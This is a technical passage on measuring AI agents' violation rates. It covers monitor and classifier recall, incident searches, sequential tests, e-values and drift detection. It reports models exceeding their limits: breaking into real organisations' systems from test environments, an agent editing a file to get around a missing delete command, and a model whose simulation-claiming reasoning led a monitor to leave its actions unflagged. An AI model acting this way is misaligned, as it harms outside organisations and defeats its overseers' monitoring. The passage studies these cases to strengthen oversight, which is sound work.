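Auto mode is a useful case because several groups have tested it in different ways. Its classifier missed nine of Anthropic's 52 real cases, which gives an exact 95% interval of 8.2% to 30.3% for the miss rate. Recall on cases like these could therefore be anywhere from 70% to 92%. The interval doesn't account for bias in the sample. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Those are probably harder for a classifier to detect too.

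*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode independently and got a very different result. It used 128 requests with clear intent but unclear limits, such as a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people had similarly named jobs. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unsafe actions the agent attempted, or 81%. The 95% interval, which allows for similarity between actions under the same request, is 74% to 87%.

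Part of the gap comes from edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. They made up 93 of the agent's 253 changes and 51 of the 115 misses. For instance, when the usual command for deleting stored files was missing, the agent edited the file that listed them. The classifier examined 91 unsafe actions and allowed 64 of them, or 70%. Ji and colleagues caution that their figure does not contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

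People can do much worse than the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or refused the agent's requests. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

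The table shows what each recall would mean for the coding agent if a review with that recall found nothing in its million actions.

| Test | Violations in the test | Recall | Upper bound per million actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, synthetic theft of data | 1,000 | 94% | 3.2 |
| Auto mode, planted dangerous commands | 1,053 | 89% | 3.4 |
| Auto mode, real cases at Anthropic | 52 | 83% | 3.6 |
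| Auto mode, ambiguous requests | 142 | 19% | 16 |
| Human testers, planted dangerous commands | 1,053 | 14% | 22 |

With either of the last two figures, the log would no longer support the branch claim. The company can't simply pick the row that seems closest to its own case, because recall depends on how obvious the violations are, which actions the reviewer sees, how tired the reviewer is and which version of the monitor is running. Edwards and colleagues say their correction is valid only if the accuracy figures carry over to the population under study. Similarly, synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, helped reduce auto mode's miss rate from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic warns against taking 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

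The same caution applies to the human figure. The testers approved actions in the middle of other work, and a person whose only task is to review a log might find far more violations. Still, the testers' falling attention is a reason to measure log reviewers' recall rather than assume it is high.

It can also be illogical to use a safeguard's recall as the recall of a log review. An action that auto mode blocks never runs, so every violation in the log is one that auto mode allowed or never examined. The same classifier would find few of these in the log, even if it stops 89% of dangerous commands in live use. To measure the review's recall, the company has to plant violations of the kind that get past the safeguard.

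### Anthropic's search for incidents in its own transcripts

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three incidents, which occurred in six of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In each incident, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

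The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but until July Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. If a company reads a random 5% of its transcripts, recall cannot exceed 5%, and a clean result supports a bound 20 times as high as the rule of three gives. Waiting for complaints would not have helped either, because Anthropic had reached two affected organisations by the time of the report and neither had noticed the intrusion.

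The July search also missed an incident. An AI agent had selected the transcripts to review, and it overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered those runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR's independent investigation. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A better judge of the selected transcripts would have missed it too, because the transcript of the incident was not among them.

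Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those more closely. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The wider search found all four known incidents, which gives a 95% lower bound on its recall of 0.05^(1/4), or 47%. The July search found three of the four, which gives a lower bound of 25%. So even on favourable assumptions, the wider search could have missed about half of all such incidents.

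Those assumptions are too favourable. Anthropic designed the wider search after studying the four incidents and looked for the feature they shared, so finding them again is weak evidence that the search would find others. Some earlier search had also been able to find each of the known incidents, so the test includes none of a kind that leaves no web address in the transcript. And all four arose from the same partner's misconfigured environments. If detecting one made it nearly certain that the search would detect the others, they count as only one success, and the lower bound falls to 5%.

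To get a better estimate of the search's recall, Anthropic could ask people who have not seen the search's instructions to produce 59 transcripts of unauthorised access, using varied routes and environments, and hide them among the 481 million. If the search found all 59, its recall for the kinds of incident they cover would be at least 95%.

### Why three in 141,006 is not an escape rate

The search found three incidents in which Claude escaped from a test. They took place in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Dividing the number of incidents by the number of runs gives about one in 47,000, which is too low because some incidents involved more than one run. Both figures leave out whatever the search missed, including the runs in which the fourth incident later came to light.

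The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so they did not break out of anything. The chance of an incident therefore depended on how many runs combined an open connection, a real system within reach and a task hard enough to make the model look elsewhere. Anthropic has not published how many runs met all three conditions.

Anthropic's simulated version of the situation, in which the only solution to the task lay outside the permitted scope, shows how much this matters. Claude Mythos 5, the model in one of the three incidents, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31%. These rates overestimate how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct. But one in 23,500 is too low an estimate for a model in the same situation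 as those in the incidents. Neither figure applies to a customer's coding agent, which works with safeguards that were switched off in the tests and has no instruction to attack anything.

A reader could make the same error on a larger scale with the 481 million transcripts. Four incidents in that many transcripts give a 95% upper bound of 1.9 per 100 million, or 4 per 100 million after dividing by a recall of 47%. But the first scan found no sign of internet access in 98% of the transcripts. Most of those runs probably had no opportunity to produce such an incident, and the search did not check them for other kinds of violation.

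### Measure recall in the same unit as the claim

Anthropic also checked whether its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Auto mode would have blocked 66% of the actions by Claude Mythos 5, 55% by Claude Opus 4.7, and 7% by an internal research model. The company's offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but about 1% of Mythos 5's, and would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that its environment was a simulation, and its reasoning led the monitor not to flag most of its actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

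These results show that a monitor's misses cluster, just as violations do. Suppose an episode contains six violations and the monitor has a 50% chance of catching each one. If its errors are independent, it misses all six only 1.6% of the time. If the agent's explanation causes it to miss either all six or none, it misses all six half the time.

The company should therefore measure recall in the same unit as its claim. For a claim about tasks, it plants whole episodes and counts how many lead to at least one confirmed violation. With 10,000 clean episodes and a recall of 80% per episode, the bound on the share of tasks with a violation rises from 3 to 3.75 in 10,000. For a claim about actions, the cautious assumption is that the monitor misses entire episodes. If it misses half of the episodes with violations, the earlier bound of 18 violations per million actions, which allowed for clustering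 with an intraclass correlation of 0.05, rises to 36 per million.

### What OpenAI's monitoring figures leave out

In March 2026, OpenAI published results from a monitor that reads the work of its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, the monitor had covered tens of millions of agent runs over five months. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them during OpenAI's own tests.

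For 20 million trajectories, for example, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.15 serious cases per million. That bound holds only if recall is 100%. If the monitor recognised only 1% of scheming agents, the bound would be 15 per million. Scheming agents would presumably try to hide what they were doing, so recall could be much lower for them than for clumsy mistakes, but we can't tell from the published figures whether it is.

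OpenAI's evidence on recall is that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of reports. Five out of five would give a lower bound on recall of 55%, and 59 out of 59 would give 95%. GovAI objects, more basically, that the comparison is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. It recommends that companies publish the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, and the share of synthetic attacks that their monitors send to human review. To turn the absence of top-level alerts into a bound, OpenAI would also have to report the exact number of trajectories and how many included an opportunity for serious misconduct.

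The share of activity that a company monitors mattered a few months later. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company's monitoring of agents' written reasoning had concentrated on internal coding rather than research workloads, such as the evaluations in which the July incident arose. The coding figures therefore provided no evidence about those workloads. A flag also does little good if nobody acts on it. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that a monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity in an internal software service on 27 June, but OpenAI let the run continue and took the service offline only after it failed on 4 July.

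OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Like Anthropic's four-out-of-four result, this is a test on a case the company already knew about when it made the changes.

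## Check a growing log without overstating confidence

The bounds so far apply when the company decides how many actions to examine before seeing any of them. But the coding agent adds about 11,000 actions to the log each day, and someone is probably watching the total. If the company announces success on the first day that the upper bound falls below the tolerated rate, an agent whose true rate is too high gets many chances to pass, and a bound computed for one fixed n doesn't account for them.

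### Extra chances to pass

The company could support its branch claim (fewer than 10 violations per million actions) with a plan, fixed in advance, that requires 300,000 actions with no violations, 474,000 with at most one, 630,000 with at most two, 775,000 with at most three, or 915,000 with at most four. Used alone, each plan gives an agent whose true rate is exactly 10 violations per million actions a 5% chance of passing.

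Now suppose the company has no plan and claims success at whichever of these points the log reaches first. The agent has a 5% chance of passing at 300,000 actions. It has a further 2.6% chance of committing one violation before 300,000 and then none until 474,000. The three later points add 1.8%, 1.4% and 1.1%. Its total chance of passing over the three months is 11.9%, more than twice the 5% the company would report.

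The chance of a wrong conclusion keeps growing as long as the company keeps checking. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that someone who continually checks an ordinary significance test is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace this warning to a 1940 paper on research into extrasensory perception. They also cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

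Checking the log repeatedly does not by itself invalidate the bound. If the company would have abandoned the claim at the first violation, the agent could pass only by having no violations, and the company can quote 3/n as its bound every day while the log stays clean. The right bound for a clean log therefore depends on what the company would have done after a violation. A customer can check this only if the company wrote down its plan beforehand.

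### Restarting the count after every repair

After each violation, a team may try to fix the agent, reset the count to zero and claim success after the first clean run of 3/p actions, where p is the tolerated violation rate. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that run is about 30,000 actions long. Suppose the fixes do nothing and the agent's true rate stays at exactly 1 in 10,000. Each attempt then has about a 5% chance of success, so a team that keeps trying will eventually pass.

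Each attempt has a 5% chance of success, so on average 0.95/0.05, or 19, attempts fail before one succeeds. Each failed attempt ends with one violation and the successful attempt has none, so the team sees 19 violations on average. Violations occur once per 10,000 actions on average, so it takes about 190,000 actions on average to complete a successful attempt.

The general formula for the average wait until the first k clean actions in a row, which Mane (2023) derives in *Factorial Moments of the Geometric Distribution of Order k*, gives the same answer. With a violation rate of p, it is

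(1 − (1 − p)^k) / (p(1 − p)^k)

Setting (1 − p)^k to 0.05 gives 0.95/(0.05p), or 19/p.

The coding agent would take 190,000 actions in about 17 days. The team would then report with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1 in 10,000. But a typical full record would contain 19 violations in 190,000 actions. The estimated rate would then be exactly 1 in 10,000, with an upper bound of about 1.5 in 10,000 even before correcting for the choice of stopping point.

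Worse agents also pass, but they take longer. The average wait is about 2 million actions for an agent at twice the tolerated rate and about 69,000 for one at half the tolerated rate. The length of the wait is therefore evidence about the agent, and the team discards that evidence at each restart.

The same problem affects systems that let an agent act alone once people have approved enough of its actions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates that ten clean approvals in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 25.9%, at 95% confidence. If each failure resets the count, an agent that fails 25.9% of the time will reach ten in a row after about 73 reviewed actions on average. The paper adds that a record of reviewed actions measures the failure rate under review, but the operator needs to know the rate without review.

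### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), lets the company check the log after every action. It works by keeping a running score:

1. The company chooses two rates before the test. One is the tolerated rate that it wants to exclude, here 1 in 10,000. The other is the rate that it expects its agent to achieve, here 1 in 100,000.
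2. The score starts at 1. It is always the probability of the log so far at the expected rate, divided by its probability at the tolerated rate.
3. Each clean action multiplies the score by 0.99999/0.9999, or about 1.00009. Each violation multiplies it by 0.00001/0.0001, or 0.1.
4. The claim passes if the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the permitted error of 5%. It fails if the score drops to 1/20.

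Wald's own limits for 5% error on each side are 19 and 1/19, so 20 and 1/20 are slightly stricter.

Without violations, the score reaches 20 after ln(20)/0.00009, or about 33,300, clean actions, compared with about 30,000 under the fixed plan. Each violation divides the score by ten, which takes ln(10)/0.00009, or about 25,600, more clean actions to make up. One violation alone never ends the test, but two within the first 17,900 actions do.

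An agent at the tolerated rate has at most a 5% chance of passing, however long the company watches. An agent at the expected rate passes at the first opportunity 72% of the time. If the company ignores the lower limit and keeps watching, this agent will eventually pass, after about 45,000 actions on average. A fixed plan that allows two violations always takes 63,000 actions, and this agent still fails it 3% of the time.

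For the branch rule, all these numbers are ten times larger if the company expects a rate of 1 in a million. A log of a million actions then supports the claim if it contains no more than two violations, whereas a plan fixed at a million actions allows four.

The choice of expected rate strongly affects an agent's chance of passing. Each violation adds 25,600 clean actions to the number required, so an agent that commits more than one violation per 25,600 actions gets further from passing on average. An agent with a rate of 1 in 20,000 commits violations half as often as the claim allows, but has only about a 51% chance of ever passing. If the company expects a rate like that, it should use 1 in 20,000 in the test. It would then need 60,000 clean actions, but each violation would add only 13,900.

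Sequential tests reduce the number of runs most when failures are common. *AgentAssay* uses Wald's sequential test to check whether a change has made an agent worse at its tasks. A fixed test needs about 100 runs per scenario to detect a drop of 10 percentage points in the success rate. In the paper's experiments, the sequential test cut the number of runs by 78%. If a log has no failures, a sequential test doesn't reduce the number of actions needed, because the fixed plan's 3/p actions are already the minimum.

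### Why the guarantee holds at every moment

Ramdas and colleagues explain tests of this kind as bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the agent's violation rate is at least 1 in 10,000. With bets that match Wald's score, the gambler gains 0.009% on each clean action and loses 90% on each violation. On average, the gambler breaks even if the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and loses money if it is higher. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

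The gambler's wealth at any moment is an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. If the gambler stops on reaching $20, and P is the chance that this ever happens, the average final wealth is at least 20P. Because the game is at best fair, no stopping strategy can raise that average above the initial $1, so P is at most 1/20.

If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. Because the bound covers every moment at once, the company may check the log whenever it likes and stop for any reason.

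The rule of three corresponds to a gambler who bets that violations never happen. The gambler reaches $20 after 29,956 clean actions, the fixed-sample figure, but loses everything at the first violation. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and advise against it. Wald's test needs about 3,300 more clean actions because its gambler keeps some money back in case of a violation.

*The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a company can use a threshold below 1/α if it commits to a maximum log length. If the company promises to stop at 50,000 actions, for example, it can lower the threshold from 20 to about 14.8, which a clean log reaches after about 30,000 actions. The company may stop earlier, but if it continues past 50,000, the chance of a false pass can exceed 5%. With one violation, the score would not reach 14.8 until about 55,500 actions, which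 is past the limit, so the agent can pass only if it has no violations.

### Upper bounds that remain valid

Wald's test checks the log against one tolerated rate. If the company wants to publish an upper bound and update it every day, it needs a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with 95% probability. With ordinary 95% bounds, the chance that at least one is wrong grows as the company computes more of them.

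The same kind of bet can produce a confidence sequence. For each possible rate, a gambler bets against that rate by dividing $1 evenly among all lower rates. The upper bound is the highest rate whose gambler has not yet reached $20. After n clean actions, the gambler betting against rate p has about (e^(pn) − 1)/(pn) dollars, which reaches 20 when pn is 4.51. The bound is therefore 4.51/n instead of 3/n, or 4.5 violations per million actions for the coding agent.

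The table compares the total number of actions needed to exclude a rate of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

| Violations so far | Fixed plan for that number of violations | Wald's test, expecting 1 in 100,000 | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 33,300 | 45,100 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 58,900 | 68,500 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 84,500 | 88,500 |
| 3 | 77,500 | 110,000 | 107,000 |

The confidence sequence needs about 50% more clean actions than the fixed plan, but the company doesn't have to guess its agent's rate, and any agent whose rate is below the tolerated one will eventually pass. This increase is in line with other applications. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) constructed intervals for averages that stayed less than twice as wide as ordinary ones while the sample grew 100,000-fold.

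A company that checks its log only occasionally can instead divide the permitted error among its checks. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) makes each check's share inversely proportional to the square of its number in the sequence. The first monthly check is allowed a 3.0% chance of error, the second 0.76% and the third 0.34%, and the total never exceeds 5%. If the coding agent's log is still clean at the third check, the bound is 5.7 per million. With a check after every action, the same schedule would give 31 per million.

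### Dependence and adaptive tests

Correlated actions remain a problem even when a test is valid at every moment. The bet is fair only if an agent that should fail has at least the tolerated chance of a violation at each action, given everything that happened before. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives an example in which this condition fails. A hidden coin toss decides whether an agent succeeds in all its missions or in none. The certificate is meant only for agents that succeed more than half the time, so this agent, which has exactly a 50% chance of success on each mission, should not qualify. But after eight successes in a row, the gambler's wealth is 1.5^8, or about $26, which is enough for a certificate. So the agent gets certified half the time, instead of at most 5% of the time.

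If violations cluster within the coding agent's episodes, the company can place one bet per episode instead of one per action. Its 10,000 clean episodes then give an upper bound of 4.5 in 10,000 on the share of episodes with a violation, and the company can update this bound after each new episode. The bound still depends on the episodes sharing no hidden cause.

A certificate also doesn't lapse when the agent gets worse. When *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* tested its software with 340 consecutive failures after certification, the certificate remained in force, as designed. The company needs a separate method to detect a later change in the agent.

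Other researchers use e-values to stop a single run that is going wrong. *E-valuator* (2025) takes the scores that a second model gives to an agent's steps and, after each step, compares how probable the scores so far would be in a failed run and in a successful one. It raises an alarm when the first probability reaches 1/α times the second, which limits false alarms to a share α of successful runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that when the method relies on a calibration sample of past runs, the exact guarantee weakens to one that holds with high probability.

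E-values can also support audits in which people choose each test after seeing the previous result. Zhou and colleagues' auditor looks for a group of inputs on which an AI system performs below a set threshold. In their experiments, it sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. Because the auditor seeks out hard cases, its results can't be used to estimate the system's average performance. Passing the audit shows that the system has no such weak group only if the auditor's strategy would eventually have found one. A company that wants to bound its agent's violation rate in normal use still needs the log, though it can add this kind of audit.

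### Stopping rules after a repair

In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) studied what should happen after a system fails its test and engineers repair the fault. Their example was software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Showing with 99% confidence that it failed in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies required 4,602 simulated emergencies without a failure.

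One proposal was to repeat the same test after each repair. This ignored the earlier failure, though it seemed conservative because it gave no credit for earlier successes. Littlewood and Wright instead set the total number of tests by how many have failed: 6,635 with one failure, 8,402 with two and 10,041 with three. A system that first fails on test 1,000 therefore has to pass another 5,635 after repair, while one that first fails on test 4,602 has to pass another 2,033.

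With one violation in the log, supporting the claim about the branch rule at 95% confidence takes 474,000 actions in total. The coding agent therefore needs another 424,000 clean actions after the repair if the violation occurs at action 50,000, or 224,000 if it occurs at action 250,000. Restarting the count would require 300,000 in both cases.

Littlewood and Wright give no credit for the repair, because nobody knows how much the fault contributed to the failure rate. The contributions of individual software faults can differ by several orders of magnitude, and some are very small. Giving no credit also prevents the company from removing a violation from the count by arguing that a new rule would have blocked it. Otherwise, the company could write a rule for each violation and always report a count of zero.

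Their totals come from a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior, and planned checks of the data do not affect a Bayesian conclusion if the prior reflects what the company believed beforehand. But the totals have the problem described at the start of this section if they are used as confidence bounds. A system whose failure rate is exactly the one the test is meant to exclude has a 1% chance of passing the first test, but a 1.6% chance of passing either the first or the second. A company that wants to state a confidence level should use the totals from Wald's test or a confidence sequence. Both methods also count earlier clean actions.

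Littlewood and Wright prefer a stricter rule, based on the chance that the system will work without failure in future. If the requirement is a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 emergencies, a system with no failures in testing again needs 4,602 tests. With one failure the total rises to 9,229, and with two to 13,855. Under this rule, the test after a failure is always longer than the one before, even if the failure came on the last test.

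All these methods count clean actions from before the repair, which is justified only if the repair cannot have raised the violation rate. Then, if the repaired agent's violation rate is above the tolerated rate, the old agent's was too, so the limit on false passes still holds. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that a bad repair could make a system much worse and that their model does not account for this.

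Some repairs to an agent come close to meeting the condition. Suppose the company adds a code rule that blocks one kind of command, then checks every action in the old log against it. If the rule would have blocked only the violation, the clean episodes would have run the same way with the rule in place. But an agent blocked by the rule in future might look for another way to get the same result. A new prompt or model version, by contrast, can change every action, so the company can't assume that the old clean actions still count.

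When a repair might have made things worse, the company should start a new test with a smaller error allowance. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) similarly gives each period of use its own error allowance. The company could allow 2.5% for the first configuration, 1.25% for the second, and halve the allowance for each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%. For a tolerated rate of 1 in 10,000, the first configuration would need 36,900 clean actions, the second 43,800 and the third 50,800. Each further restart adds about 6,900. If the company sets this schedule before the first test, the chance of ever passing an agent that is at or above the tolerated rate is at most 5%, even if the repairs do nothing or make the agent worse.

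## Detect drift and decide which old records still count

Even if a company makes no changes to its agent, after six months the agent may have different tools, different users and a model that the supplier has updated. Drift is a change of this kind that alters the violation rate. A long log does not protect against drift, because most of its records predate the change.

### What changes under a running agent

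The company knows when it makes its own changes, such as a new model version, a revised prompt or a broader permission. Other changes come from outside. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a paper on validating agents, lists three things to watch: the agent's memory and the documents it retrieves, the versions and formats of its tools, and its environment and workload. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) studies the written procedures that agents follow and collects 107 real cases of drift from package registries and changelogs. Its categories include moved web addresses, changed data formats and new login methods.

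Attackers change too, and *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* proves that no finite clean test can rule out an attacker who waits until the test is over.

An agent's behavior can drift even if its model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent in March and April 2026 to three changes in the surrounding software. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort, added a prompt instruction to write less, and introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test missed the bug. The complaints at first looked like normal variation because each change affected different users at different times. Anthropic's evaluations also did not reproduce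 the problems. The complaints were about quality, not broken limits, but an agent that loses its reasons for earlier steps could plausibly lose track of a restriction too.

### How 900,000 old actions hide 100,000 new ones

Suppose the first 900,000 actions in the coding agent's log come from configuration 14 and the last 100,000 from configuration 15, which has a new model. If the log contains no violations and the actions are independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 violations per million actions. The actions from configuration 15 alone give a bound of 30 per million. A customer who starts today will get configuration 15, so only the bound of 30 per million applies to them.

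Pooling can even support a claim that the current configuration's records contradict. Suppose configuration 14 had no violations and configuration 15 had four. Four violations in the pooled million actions are just few enough to support the branch claim of fewer than 10 per million. But configuration 15 accounts for only 100,000 of those actions, and four violations in 100,000 give a lower bound of 13.7 per million, which contradicts the claim. The pooled rate is a fair average for the three months, but it understates the rate for the agent now running.

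When the company knows the date of a change, it can split the log at that date. For changes that nobody announced, it needs a method that detects when the rate has risen.

### CUSUM step by step

The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It resembles Wald's sequential test, but it looks for evidence that the rate has gone up, and it never stops looking:

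1. The company chooses a normal rate, here 1 violation in 100,000 actions, and a raised rate that it wants to detect, here 1 in 10,000.
2. The score starts at 0. After each action, the company adds the logarithm of the action's probability at the raised rate divided by its probability at the normal rate. A violation adds ln(10), or 2.30, and a clean action subtracts about 0.00009.
3. If the score falls below 0, the company sets it back to 0.
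4. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold, h.

The reset stops old clean actions from hiding new violations. Without it, 900,000 clean actions would lower the score to −81, and about 35 violations would only bring it back to 0. With the reset, the first violation after a clean year counts as much as it would have on the first day.

A detector that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so statisticians measure the average run length, which is the average number of actions before an alarm if the rate never rises. According to *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015), a CUSUM threshold of h guarantees an average run length of at least e^h. To get an average of at least 10 million actions between false alarms, the company can set h to ln(10,000,000), or about 16.1.

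After the violation rate rises to 1 in 10,000, violations add an average of 0.00023 (2.30/10,000) to the score per action, and clean actions subtract 0.00009. The score therefore climbs by about 0.00014 per action and reaches 16.1 after about 115,000 actions, or about ten days at 11,000 actions a day. By then the agent has committed about 11 violations.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which uses such methods to detect when a language model starts making things up, explains why no detector can avoid a delay. Each observation supplies limited evidence on average, and a stricter limit on false alarms requires more evidence before raising an alarm. CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay among all methods with the same average run length, as *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) notes. This assumes that the company chose the right two rates.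 If the true rate rises only to 3 in 100,000, the score still falls on average, and the alarm may take a very long time to go off.

The threshold of 16.1 is also far stricter than necessary. The guarantee holds for any kind of data, and it is extremely loose for rare events. If actions are independent, the true average is about 300 billion actions between false alarms, and a threshold of about 5.8 is enough for an average of 10 million. With that lower threshold, CUSUM detects the tenfold rise after about 40,000 actions and four violations.

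When violations cluster, a single episode can set off the alarm at the lower threshold, because it takes only three violations within about 12,000 actions. A company whose claim is about tasks can avoid this by running the detector on episodes instead of individual actions.

### Sliding windows and e-detectors

A simpler approach is to look only at recent actions, such as the last 100,000. The length of this window is hard to choose because a short window contains too few violations to show a change, and a long one takes too long to fill with new records.

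ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, adjusts the window length automatically. After each action, it tries the possible splits of the window into an older and a newer part. If the observed rates in the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it discards the older part. While the true rate stays constant, each check wrongly discards records with probability at most δ. If the true rates in the two parts differ by more than twice the threshold, ADWIN shortens the window with probability at least 1 − δ.

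ADWIN needs no assumption about the old or new rate, but its original form is too insensitive for rare violations. Its threshold depends on the size of the smaller part of the log. With 900,000 actions before the change and δ at 5%, the threshold cannot fall below about 0.3%. That is more than 30 times the raised rate of 1 in 10,000, so ADWIN would not detect this rise however long the company waited. A variant that uses the low variance of rare events is more sensitive, but it relies on an approximation instead of the strict guarantee.

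*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) applies the betting argument behind e-values to drift. At every action, a new gambler joins with $1 and bets from then on that the violation rate has risen. The e-detector's score is the gamblers' total wealth. For the coding agent, each action adds $1 to the total, then multiplies it by 0.99991 if the action is clean or by 10 if it is a violation. The alarm goes off when the total reaches $10 million.

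If the rate has not risen, the gamblers' bets are at best fair, so their total wealth is on average at most the number of dollars they brought. An alarm requires $10 million, so a false alarm takes at least 10 million gamblers, and therefore 10 million actions, on average. The proof assumes only that the next action's chance of a violation is no higher than the normal rate, whatever happened before, so the actions need not be independent.

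This detector responds to the tenfold rise after about 50,000 actions and five violations, almost as fast as the CUSUM with the lower threshold.

| Detector | Alarm threshold | Actions between false alarms, on average | Actions until it detects the tenfold rise | Violations by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, guaranteed threshold | 16.1 | At least 10 million, in fact about 300 billion | 115,000 | 11 |
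| CUSUM, calculated threshold | 5.8 | About 10 million if actions are independent | 40,000 | 4 |
| E-detector | 10 million | At least 10 million | 50,000 | 5 |

The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the company can average detectors designed for several raised rates instead of guessing one. Shin and colleagues tested a method of this kind on eight seasons of scores from the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. Set to average at least 1,000 games between false alarms, it detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

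A detector with a high average run length can still raise many early false alarms. One that raises a false alarm immediately half the time and otherwise waits 20 million actions has an average of 10 million, but it is useless. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that e-detectors prevent such frequent early alarms. With a threshold of b, the chance of a false alarm within t actions is at most t/b. For the coding agent, that is at most 10% in the first million actions.

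A company that wants to limit the chance of ever having a false alarm can give later gamblers less money, so that they start with at most $1 in total. The delay in detecting a change then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

The normal rate is often unknown, especially after a clean log. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) constructs detectors that don't need to know the rate before or after the change. They cannot detect a change that happened before the agent's first action, because the agent would look the same as one that was always bad. For a rate claim, the company can more easily use the tolerated rate as the normal rate. An alarm is then evidence that the agent no longer meets the claim, and changes that keep the rate within the tolerated limit don't matter.

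### Violation counts respond too late

All these detectors respond only after violations have occurred. It may be acceptable to learn that something has changed from four or five pushes to the wrong branch, but not from four or five data leaks. If the leak rate rose from 5 to 50 per 100 million actions, a CUSUM with the threshold of 16.1 would respond only after 11 leaks and about 23 million actions, which is nearly six years of work.

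Missed violations add to the delay. The CUSUM raises an alarm only after reviewers have found 11 violations, so if they find half of them, the agent commits about 23 before the alarm. The detector also doesn't count a violation until someone has confirmed it, so if reviewers read the log once a month, the alarm can't come until the next monthly review.

Violation counts can therefore confirm a large change in how often a common violation occurs, but the company cannot rely on them to detect drift in time. It needs to track events that happen more often and do less harm.

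### Faster signals and what they miss

Blocked attempts are the closest substitute. If safeguards normally block 1 in 1,000 of the agent's actions and the rate rises to 1 in 100, a CUSUM with the same threshold of 16.1 detects the change after about 1,100 actions, or two to three hours of the coding agent's work. Detection still takes about 11 events, but the safeguards stop each of those actions before it runs.

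The blocked rate depends on the safeguard as well as the agent. It rises when the company makes a rule stricter, even if the agent hasn't changed. It falls when the safeguard breaks or the agent finds a way around it. The company most needs to notice these last two cases, so it should investigate a sudden drop in blocked attempts too.

Near misses are sequences of actions that often lead to a violation, such as reading customer records and then opening a network connection. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes a monitor that estimates at each step how likely the run is to end in a violation. It typically flags a run three to four steps before the violation. At its better settings, it detects over 90% of violations and flags fewer than 15% of safe runs. A monitor that checks each step separately for dangerous keywords detected 44.7%, often too late.

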